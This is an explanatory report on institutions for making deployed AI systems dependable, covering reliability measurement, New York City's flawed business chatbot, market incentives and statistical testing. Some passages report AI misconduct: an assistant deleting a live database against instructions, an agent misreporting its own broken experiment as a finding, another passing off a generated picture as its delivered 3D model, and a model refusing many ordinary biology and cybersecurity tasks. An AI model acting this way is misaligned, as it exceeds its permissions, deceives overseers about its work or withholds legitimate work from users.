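# Institutions for Making Deployed AI Systems Dependable

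## What dependability means and where deployed AI falls short

The dependability of a system is the degree to which people can justifiably trust the service it gives them. Engineers developed the idea for computers in general, and it now matters a great deal for artificial intelligence (AI), which has moved into ordinary work before anyone has settled how to check it. In August 2026, 53% of employees in the United States used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day (Gallup, 2026). *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reported that 47% of employees in the second quarter of 2026 said their organisation had integrated AI tools, up from 41% a quarter earlier. Another fifth did not know whether it had. These figures count any use at all, from tidying an email to running software unattended, so they show how many people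 have contact with AI but are a poor guide to how heavily anyone relies on it.

Buying an AI system is easy, but predicting when it will fail, connecting it safely to an organisation's existing software, and deciding who is responsible for any damage are much harder. People who agree on these problems still disagree about which institutions, standards or laws would help.

### Dependability, reliability and capability

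*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the product of an effort to agree on terms that began in 1980, gives the two standard definitions of dependability. The older one is the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", so a system that happens to work well does not qualify if nobody has evidence that it can be trusted. By the newer one, a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Somebody has to decide what is acceptable for each use, because a wrong answer about eviction law can leave a family homeless, while a wrong answer from the same software about library hours is only a nuisance.

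Dependability includes several properties. Availability means that the system is ready when people need it. Reliability, in the general engineering sense, means that it keeps giving correct service, and safety means that it causes no catastrophe. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations, and maintainability is how easily people can repair and change the system. Security overlaps with these properties and adds confidentiality.

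Avižienis and his co-authors also distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as synonyms. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is an incorrect internal state, and a failure occurs when the service delivered is no longer correct. Many errors never cause a failure. Software can also fail while fully meeting its specification, if the specification describes the job badly. This is a particular concern for AI, because hardly anyone could write a complete specification of "answer business owners' questions correctly".

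For AI systems, it helps to define reliability more precisely as how consistently, robustly and predictably a system does a task it is able to do. A consistent system gives the same result when someone repeats the task. A robust system still works after harmless changes, such as a reworded request. A predictable system fails where people expect it to. Predictability includes calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same distinctions but counts safety as a fourth part of reliability.

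Dependability differs from capability, which is what a system can do at all and is usually reported as an average success rate. Two systems can each score 90% on a set of tasks even though one fails the same tenth of the tasks every time and the other fails any given task one time in ten. An organisation can keep the first system away from the tasks it always fails, but it has to check everything the second one does.

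### The system and its supply chain

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model together with the software, tools, data, permissions and human procedures around it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, over several steps and with limited human direction. People tend to test the model, even though they will depend on the whole system. An excellent model connected to an out-of-date rulebook will give well-written but outdated advice.

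Between the model and the person who suffers from a mistake there are usually several organisations.

| Role | What it usually knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (builds the model) | The training data, internal test results and known weaknesses | The model's behaviour, and when a new version replaces an old one |
| Integrator (builds the model into a product) | The added software, instructions and data sources | Which tools and records the model can reach |
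| Deployer (puts the product to use) | The work itself, the rules that govern it, the cost of a mistake | Whether to launch, what to warn people about, when to stop |
| User | The problem at hand | Whether to act on the output |
| Affected person | The harm, once it has happened | Often nothing |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. A bank that builds its own assistant on another company's model is both integrator and deployer. Even so, the developer rarely knows what harm a mistake will cause, and the deployer, who does know, rarely sees how the developer trained and tested the model. The affected person may not know that an AI system was involved.

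### Three gaps

The measurement gap is that nobody reports reliability in a form that buyers can compare. Developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and the score is nearly always an average success rate. It leaves out whether the system would pass the same task twice, whether rephrasing a request would make it fail, and whether it gives any warning when it is likely to be wrong. A buyer can therefore learn which of two products is more capable but has to guess which is more reliable. Deployers collect their own figures once a system is running, but each picks its own definition of a correct answer and its own denominator.

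An AI system becomes really useful when it can read an organisation's files, call its other programs and act on somebody's behalf. The integration gap is the lack of an agreed specification covering all of this. Integrators have to decide case by case which records the system may read, which actions need a person's approval, and how to undo what the agent did. They also have to decide how another program can tell that a request comes from an agent, and on whose authority. Written instructions are a weak substitute for permissions that software enforces. In an incident that Rabanser and colleagues mention, the coding company Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

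Deployed AI also has an accountability gap, because responsibility is spread along the supply chain. After a failure, the developer can blame the integrator's instructions, the integrator can blame the model, and the deployer can blame both suppliers and cite the disclaimer that the user clicked through. Each may be partly right. Contracts settle some of this among the companies, but the affected person is not a party to them. The gap is unfair to that person and, just as seriously, gives companies less reason to spend money on preventing failures if they expect somebody else to bear the losses.

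### How small errors compound

Organisations give agents jobs that can run to dozens of steps, and low error rates add up over that many steps. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that one failed step ruins the job. A job of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With a 99% success rate per step, an agent finishes a 70-step job about half the time (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.495). At 99.9% per step it finishes about 93% of such jobs, and at 95% fewer than 3%. To complete 99 out of 100 of these jobs, it must fail no more than roughly one step in 7,000.

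So a system can score very high on single questions and still perform poorly on long jobs. But the formula does not reliably forecast performance, because real steps are not independent, and its estimate can be too high or too low.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimates how many jobs an agent finishes when its failures cluster. An agent might fail every step of one job in a hundred, because that job involves a file format it cannot read, and never fail otherwise. It would still have a 99% success rate per step, but it would also finish 99% of its jobs. An agent can also finish a job despite a failed step if it notices the failure and successfully tries again.

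The assumption that steps fail independently is too optimistic when the 99% success rate comes from tests of single steps on clean inputs. In a real job, each step builds on the output of earlier steps, including flaws too small to count as failures, so the success rate may fall as the job goes on. If it falls evenly from 99% at the first step to 97% at the last, the agent finishes only about 24% of 70-step jobs. Assuming independence also makes checking look more effective than it is. A second model that catches nine in ten mistakes on a general test will catch far fewer of the first model's mistakes if both models tend to miss the same things. The deployer can learn which effect is larger in a particular workplace only by measuring whole jobs.

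### New York City's business chatbot

A New York City chatbot illustrates all three gaps, and its public record is unusually full. The city put it into service in September 2023 and announced it that October as part of MyCity, an online portal for city services. In the press release, quoted by the local newsroom THE CITY (2024), the city promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". According to the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools CY 2023* (2024), the chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Microsoft supplied the cloud services, and Nuvalence, a services firm, handled the implementation. The summary describes the training data as "proprietary to the vendor". The chatbot's users were business owners, but a wrong answer would mostly hurt their workers and tenants.

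In March 2024, The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* revealed the wrong answers. When journalists asked whether landlords had to accept tenants with housing vouchers, the chatbot said no, although city law forbids turning such tenants away, with a minor exception. It also said that restaurants could refuse cash and that employers could take workers' tips, both of which are illegal. One reporter at one point got the correct answer about vouchers, but when ten staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one. That would be almost impossible if errors were rare and random. The errors clustered on particular questions, so good average accuracy would not have helped a landlord who asked one of them.

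It is still unclear what the city tested before launch. At a council hearing in October 2024, Alex Foard, an official from the technology office, could not say and said he would have to go back to the team, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024). More than a year later, the office sent the city's auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the summary had too little detail to judge whether the test had covered wrong or inconsistent answers.

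The office and the auditors disagreed about how to measure the performance of the chatbot in use. The office put accuracy above 95% every week. The auditors objected that it had divided by a count of "prompts recorded" instead of the number of questions asked, which would have given between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Their figures for user dissatisfaction were further apart. Over July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions, 70 clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and 50 of those were unhappy. The auditors divided the 50 by the 70 to get 71% dissatisfaction. The office preferred a figure of 2.25%, which is close to the 50 as a share of all questions. Neither figure is an error rate, because annoyed users are probably more likely to click, and users who receive a plausible wrong answer usually don't know it.

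The office's August report recorded no inconsistent responses, but when the auditors asked the same question about restaurant trash twice, they got a refusal and then a detailed answer. Changing "kid 5 year old" to "5 year old kid" turned a useless reply about summer camps into a full one. The auditors did not claim that their tests were representative, so these examples show that responses were inconsistent but not how often.

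The chatbot did not match the instructions on its own page. After the first news reports, the city added a warning to the page that nobody should use the responses as legal or professional advice. THE CITY reported that when journalists then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. The page also told users to check answers against the links provided, but The Markup had found that answers often came without links. In the summer of 2024 the city replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, a change that its technology chief, Matthew Fraser, described in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). Foard told the council that the upgrade had reduced errors, and it may well have, but he had no figures to offer. A year later the auditors were still getting inconsistent answers, possibly because the office kept updating the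 data behind the chatbot.

As for who was responsible, Microsoft declined to discuss its role. Nuvalence's co-founder had told people at a panel in March 2024 to "expect some bumps". On the same panel, the city's commissioner for small business services alluded to Air Canada, which was sued after its chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds. "That can't happen to government," the commissioner said. Fraser's office maintained the chatbot and paid for the vendor's licences, according to his testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). Yet Foard, from the same office, left it to the tool's "business owners" to judge whether it worked, apparently meaning the city unit in charge of it.

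The Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams conceded the answers were "wrong in some areas". He kept the chatbot online, and in March 2025 the city extended it to general government services, still under the label of a beta test. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for savings against a $12 billion budget gap, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. His spokesperson said in The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) that a member of his transition team had seen the press coverage. The chatbot was gone by 4 February, some 22 months after the first exposé. Nobody established whether any business had acted on the bad advice. When the state comptroller's auditors checked again in 2026, the city still had no formal process for hearing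 public concerns about AI, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A new city office with that duty was due by June, but by late summer City Hall had budgeted six posts for it and announced little else.

### Institutions, defined by what they do

An institution here means any lasting arrangement that does one of six jobs: measuring how systems behave, setting standards, verifying that systems meet them, assigning responsibility, enforcing the rules, and learning from failure. It can be a government agency, an insurer, a standard contract or a shared set of tests. In New York, journalists did much of the measuring and auditors attempted some verification, but enforcement was missing. The technology office disagreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations, and nothing required it to accept them.

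Proposals for filling these gaps differ over what should be done first and who should do it. Some people expect better models and demanding customers to solve most of the problem, since unreliable products lose sales. Others want shared reliability tests, so that buyers can compare more than average scores. Supporters of integration standards want agreement in advance on how AI systems connect to tools and data, and how people authorise them. Under independent verification, outside bodies would assess systems against set criteria. Those who favour liability and insurance would make the companies best placed to prevent harm pay for it, with premiums that reflect the risk. Public regulation would make good practice a legal duty, with an authority to enforce it. Advocates of incident reporting and investigation want the whole industry to learn from every serious failure.

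Many people hold several of these views at once. The disagreements are largely about facts: whether reliability rises with capability, whether tests before release predict behaviour in use, and whether a verifier can be trusted when it is paid by the company it verifies.

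## The case for relying on better models and demanding customers

Some people think AI needs no new institutions to become dependable, or at least none yet. They expect better models to remove many of today's failures, and customers who lose money on the rest to switch suppliers. Courts, consumer-protection agencies and the regulators that already oversee banks and medicines would handle what remains. New rules would also delay useful products and might be out of date before they took effect.

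Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, made a version of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wrote that AI companies, large and small, should be free to compete and to build as fast as they can, and that existing law already forbids most of the bad things people might do with AI. The White House took a related position in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, released on 20 March 2026. The framework followed a December 2025 executive order and, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, went beyond earlier White House strategy papers by asking Congress to legislate. Its proposals are nonbinding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

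The White House advised Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", and to rely instead on existing regulators with expertise in their sectors and on industry-led standards. Under its proposal, Congress would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but states would keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws.

This position is more limited than Andreessen's. The administration opposes a new regulator and a patchwork of state rules, but it wants Congress to require safeguards for children on AI services. It also accepts some government testing, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published evaluations of several models, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

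### How customers would make vendors improve

A careful buyer starts with a pilot in which its staff mark the system's results on a sample of the buyer's own work. If the system does well enough, the buyer puts it to use but keeps people checking the output wherever a mistake would be expensive. A large customer can also negotiate service-level terms, in which the vendor promises a measured standard of service and usually agrees to refund part of the fee if it misses that standard. A customer who is still unhappy can switch vendors.

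Vendors can then charge more for reliable products, because customers spend less on checking them. Suppose a mistake costs the buyer $500, checking one job costs $10, and a checker catches 80% of mistakes. Checking is worthwhile if the error rate is above 10 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 2.5%. With a system that gets 4% of jobs wrong, the buyer checks everything and loses $14 a job: $10 on checking and $4 on the mistakes that slip through. With a system that gets 1% wrong, the buyer stops checking and loses $5 a job. The vendor of the second system can therefore charge almost $9 more per job and still win the contract.

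The research group Epoch AI in effect ran a trial of leading models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and marked the results by the standard Epoch applies to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. But Fable 5.1 had become good enough at producing basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that the newer models still fell short of the employee standard.

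According to the theory, a customer should behave this way, handing over the work that passes and keeping the rest. But Epoch evaluates AI for a living, and few companies could run such a test or would have noticed what was wrong with GPT-6 Astra's experiment.

Service-level terms are harder to use for AI than for ordinary software. A contract can promise 99.9% availability because both sides can measure it. Before a contract can promise correct answers, the two sides must agree on what counts as correct and who decides. New York's technology office and its auditors could not even agree on how to count dissatisfied users.

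### Evidence from freelance work and software

Supporters can point to very fast progress on work that customers pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent received the same brief and files as the professional, and three people compared the two results. The agent succeeded if a majority judged its work at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

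The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score by mid-2026 was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the best result of a year earlier. The new model also cost less to use than its predecessor. Better models were only part of the improvement. For its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. This hardly weakens the argument, since customers buy whole systems and benefit from better tools as well as better models.

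The index suits the market argument unusually well because it measures whether a client would accept the work. But Fable 5.2 still failed on nearly six projects in ten, and a client needs to know which ones. The index excludes projects that require discussion with the client or teamwork. It also doesn't show whether reliability rises with capability, as it must if the market argument is to rely mainly on better models.

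*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software firm whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months. The chief measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The 564 developers with at least three active months wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, though it should have risen if the additional code had been careless.

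The firm was also a demanding customer, or at least one willing to switch vendors. It started with the coding tool Cursor, added Anthropic's Claude Code around the time of the announcement, and had dropped Cursor by February 2026. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, so a vendor would lose a lot of money if such a customer left.

AI probably did not cause the whole doubling. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated an increase of about 46%. The changes in code review are harder to reconcile with the market argument. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from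 about 19% to 84%. In the theory, a customer relaxes its checks after finding that mistakes have become rare, but this company let work bypass human reviewers because the workload per reviewer had doubled. Reversals miss any defect that nobody has noticed yet, and He and colleagues say that they cannot rule out a decline in quality. Their results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence about problems that build up slowly.

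People can accept this progress and still want new institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think existing institutions need serious reform. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. This criticism supports the market side, because delaying a reliable product also does harm.

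### What buyers cannot see

The main objection comes from the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which discusses used cars whose faults only the seller knows. In a dollar version of his example, owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, with every value equally common, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. If the price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. The same happens at any other price, so the market collapses even though every sale would have made both sides better off.

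The market for AI has not collapsed. A milder version of the problem seems more likely, in which vendors spend their money on raising capability scores because buyers can compare them. A company that spent heavily on making its product consistent would have trouble proving that it was, and could not charge customers for the expense.

Defenders of the market have a good reply. Akerlof himself described how guarantees and brand names can overcome the problem. An AI vendor also wants its customers to renew every month, whereas a used-car seller may never meet the buyer again. And AI vendors know less about their products than Akerlof's car owners know about their cars. They often have no idea how well a product will handle a particular customer's work, so both sides can learn from a pilot.

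Private testers also sell or give away information that buyers lack. The analyst firm Signal65 tested Claude Fable 5.1 the day after its release in September 2026 and found that it made 42% fewer errors, weighted by importance, than the previous leader. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model often refused tasks that touched on biology or cybersecurity, so the testers let other Claude models take over. This happened in 74% of tasks on SRE Bench, and the score drops from 22.9% to 10.7% if those tasks count as failures. Buyers would want to know that before signing a contract. Still, these are mostly average scores.

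Customers who buy repeatedly learn most about failures that are common and easy to spot, and have a much harder time learning about rare ones. If a pilot of 300 representative jobs turns up no failures, the buyer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To be as confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, the buyer would need about 3,000 jobs without a failure. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so a customer would have had to run some 300 trial jobs a week to finish a test of that size before the next version arrived. The old version's reputation is some evidence of how reliable the new one is, but the customer would have to test the new version to measure its failure rate.

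Some failures stay hidden even after delivery. In the Center for AI Safety's tests, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, along with an attractive picture that supposedly showed the model but had been made with an image generator. A client would have had to open the 3D file to find out. Clients can't yet rely on software to catch such failures. The Center's automated judge ranked the AI models correctly but credited GPT-5.5 with almost three times as many successes as human judges did.

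### People outside the contract

Even a perfectly informed customer will ignore some harm if other people suffer it. Suppose that, for the buyer who stops checking when the error rate falls to 1%, each mistake also costs a stranger $4,500. The total expected loss is $50 a job without checks and $20 with them, including the cost of checking. The buyer still saves money by not checking, because it bears only $5 of the $50 loss.

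Software reviewers may already bear the burden of AI tools that other people choose. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. A contributor can choose a tool that saves him an hour but adds two hours to a reviewer's work, and the vendor will count him as a satisfied customer. The tenants and workers whom New York's chatbot could have harmed had even less to do with its purchase.

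The market side relies on general law to protect the stranger. If the stranger can recover the $4,500 from the buyer, the buyer has a reason to check, and will demand better products from its vendor. But the stranger must discover that an AI system was involved, prove that it caused the loss, and find it worth suing. The White House would also limit the law's reach by stopping states from penalising developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". If a New York landlord turned away a tenant because a chatbot wrongly told him he could, he would be breaking the law, and the tenant could pursue him. Under that rule, though, the state might have no way to penalise the developer whose model gave the advice.

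### What would have to be true

The view holds for a given use of AI if all of these conditions are met:

1. Customers can detect the failures that matter, before purchase or soon after, for less than the system saves them.
2. Those failures happen often enough, and do little enough damage each time, for customers to learn from them before something terrible happens.
3. Customers can switch to a better product, and vendors know how to build one.
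4. Most of the harm falls on the customer, or the people who suffer it can make the customer or vendor pay under existing law.
5. Customers keep records of what went wrong and act on them when they next buy.

A software company nearly meets these conditions. It uses the product thousands of times a month, can reverse many mistakes, and can choose among rival suppliers, although a security flaw that nobody finds for a year would violate the first two conditions. A city chatbot that advises landlords falls much further short, because tenants bear the harm and cannot switch to another city government.

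Even the United States government has struggled to meet the fifth condition, which sounds like the easiest. The Wilson Center reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found four agencies that were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. One of them was the General Services Administration, which negotiates AI deals for the rest of the government.

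## The case for shared reliability tests

A company that wants to know how often an AI system will fail has to run its own trial, and the next company has to run nearly the same one. Supporters of shared tests think this is the problem to fix first, because service-level contracts, insurance premiums and legal duties are easier to set once both sides accept a figure for how often a product fails. These supporters include metrology institutes (national measurement laboratories), university researchers who evaluate AI, and MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks. In *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, a proposal from an MLCommons working group, McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) argue that companies have adopted agents more slowly than the agents have improved because nobody could test them reliably.

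Useful tests are hard to sell because their results are close to what economists call a public good, meaning something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to withhold from people who haven't paid. Suppose a good test of customer-service agents costs $2 million to build and would save each of 500 buyers $20,000 in trials. The total savings would be $10 million, but no single buyer would pay for the test because it would save only $20,000. A vendor might pay if it expected to do well, but its rivals would point out that it had chosen the questions. Private testers recover some of their costs through subscriptions, though a result is hard to keep secret once a vendor starts advertising it.

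MLCommons cites car crash tests as a precedent. By its account, cars with a five-star safety rating went from a negligible share of one large market to more than 86% over several decades. Safety laws and engineering also improved in those decades, so the ratings alone don't explain the increase. But few car buyers could have run a crash test themselves, and most AI buyers are in a similar position.

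### How to build a reliability test

When MLCommons (2025) held a summit on agent reliability with France's national metrology laboratory, the University of Oxford and others, it asked its members what evaluations they would need before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund.

The testers begin by writing down the conditions of use: which requests the agent must handle, which tools it has, and which cases it must pass to a person. They then draw tasks in proportion to how often each kind comes up in practice, except that they draw extra tasks for rare but dangerous requests. For example, if attempted fraud makes up 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 will contain about three attempts, too few to judge how the agent handles fraud. The testers therefore draw a larger batch of fraud cases and report the results separately, but give them a weight of only 1% in the overall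 failure rate.

Reliability tests run each task several times. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues sent to the US government, recommends this because a single success may be luck. Their study used five runs per task. If an agent approves a refund on three of five identical attempts, a tester who stopped after one run would probably record an approval and miss the inconsistency.

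Testers next make changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the request, reordering the fields in the customer's record, or making the payment tool time out. The Princeton researchers found that agents often handled broken tools well but had trouble when requests were reworded, a weakness that a test with fixed wording cannot detect. Testers can also ask the agent how confident it is and compare its stated confidence with the results, since a shop can send doubtful cases to a person only if the agent can identify them.

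Some failures do much more damage than others. Suppose agent A gets 3% of a shop's refunds wrong and each mistake costs $5 to correct, while agent B gets only 0.2% wrong but each mistake costs $500. B makes far fewer mistakes, but they cost the shop an average of $1 per refund, compared with 15 cents for A. Even a cost-weighted average can hide a rare disaster, so it helps to report the worst kinds of failure separately. Princeton University's protocol measures how often an agent breaks explicit rules and how much harm results when it does.

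Shared reliability tests depend on accurate marking. If 2% of an answer key is wrong, a perfect agent will appear to fail 2% of the time, and nobody can use the test to show that a product fails less than 1% of the time. The Princeton team found wrong answers and ambiguous instructions in existing benchmarks, which distorted the calibration results in particular.

The testers have to repeat all this whenever the developer replaces the model or the shop changes its refund policy.

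### What a clean result proves

If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the probability that it completes *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no failures are observed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, because any higher rate would make that result even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

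The same rule limits what a buyer can learn from a pilot. A test that turns up a failure or two can support the same claim as a clean one, but it has to be longer:

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
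| Fails less than 1 time in 100,000 | 300,000 | 475,000 | 630,000 |

Short tests can reject good products. If the standard demanded 300 clean runs, an agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs would have a 26% chance of being rejected, even though its failure rate is a tenth of the 1% that the claim allows.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of the same task often aren't. Running 60 tasks five times each gives 300 runs, but if the agent always passes or always fails a given task, the repeats add no information about the failure rate, and the bound is 3/60, or 5%. Evaluators therefore need to know how much of the variation comes from the choice of tasks and how much from chance differences between runs of the same task. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's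 measurement agency, recommend statistical models that separate these sources of variation and estimate how hard each question is.

### When testing is not enough

A test with 300,000 runs is expensive but possible for software, because testers can run many copies at once. At a dollar a run, it costs $300,000, excluding marking.

Some systems have to be far more reliable than that. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) covers software with maximum allowed failure rates ranging from one in ten million hours to one in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting the stricter figure would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand.

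Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but they too need an impractical amount of testing to support such low failure rates. In the second approach, separate teams write several versions of the program, and the versions vote. This works very well if the versions fail independently, but nobody can show that they do without an impractical amount of testing. The same difficulty arises when one AI model checks another.

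Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about requirements that engineers might meet but could not demonstrate that they had met. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that the immediate prompt was a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems. They found that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice and models of how a system's parts fail together, supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours.

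Few uses of AI need anything like that. Researchers at Princeton University suggested that agents working unsupervised in critical infrastructure would probably need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, and wrote in March 2026 that no agent came close. Testers can check the lower figure with a few thousand runs, but the higher one requires hundreds of thousands.

Beyond that, it is more practical to limit what a failure can do than to keep testing the agent. If the shop's payment software rejects every refund above $200, engineers have to show only that the software enforces this limit, not that the agent will never try to send $20,000. The software may be a few hundred lines of ordinary code, which they can check exhaustively or prove correct. The remaining evidence would come from a small-scale launch with careful records, and from a demonstration that staff can reverse what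 the agent did. These measures don't make the agent itself more reliable, so they are useful only where a simple rule can separate disastrous actions from ordinary ones. Such a rule is easy to write for payments but very hard to write for legal advice.

### Certifying a company and certifying a product

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, doesn't include a reliability test. It is a management standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An auditor who certifies a company against it confirms that the company has policies for AI, people responsible for them, a way to assess risks, and procedures for checking and correcting its own work. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a certified company could sell an agent that gets 5% of refunds wrong, provided that it had assessed the risk and followed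 its procedures.

A performance standard specifies a test and a pass mark. Its certificate would confirm that a particular version of a product met the mark under stated conditions, for example that it failed on fewer than 1% of refund requests in English. It would not confirm that the company could spot a decline in the next version, which good management procedures are meant to ensure. Buyers need both this certificate and one for management procedures, but only the second exists, and they could easily mistake it for proof that the product works.

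MLCommons describes the two kinds of standard as complementary, with ISO setting broad objectives by consensus and benchmarks turning them into numbers. This division of labour suits MLCommons, which writes benchmarks, but it is also sensible, because a committee that needs international consensus cannot replace test questions every few months. ISO and IEC also publish more technical documents. ISO/IEC 25059 lists the qualities an AI system should have, without setting pass marks, and the 42119 series, to which MLCommons contributes, deals with testing. There is much less guidance for agents. Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, reported after a 2026 standards summit in Glasgow that formal ISO guidance was still at an early planning stage. Companies can choose whether to follow ISO standards unless a contract or law requires them to. The European Union intends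 to use its own harmonised standards to encourage compliance.

### Who is writing the tests

NIST is the most obvious body to write a common reliability test, and the Princeton researchers asked it to do so. It has experience and a reputation for neutrality, but it cannot make anyone take a test. The part of NIST that works most closely with AI companies is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until this autumn. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers, and its evaluations concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

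The center's guidance reflects those priorities. In January it released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as covering how to choose a benchmark, run the test and report the results. Its latest draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced on 24 November, is about uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Measuring uplift is useful for judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but a shop can't use it to check whether an agent treats two identical customers alike.

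A separate NIST programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, is closer to what supporters of shared tests want. Outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. NIST (2026) hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, but the programme launched in July with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the tasks are controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), reviewing variants in the human genome, and recognising public-safety events in video. None resembles the office work that most businesses would give an agent.

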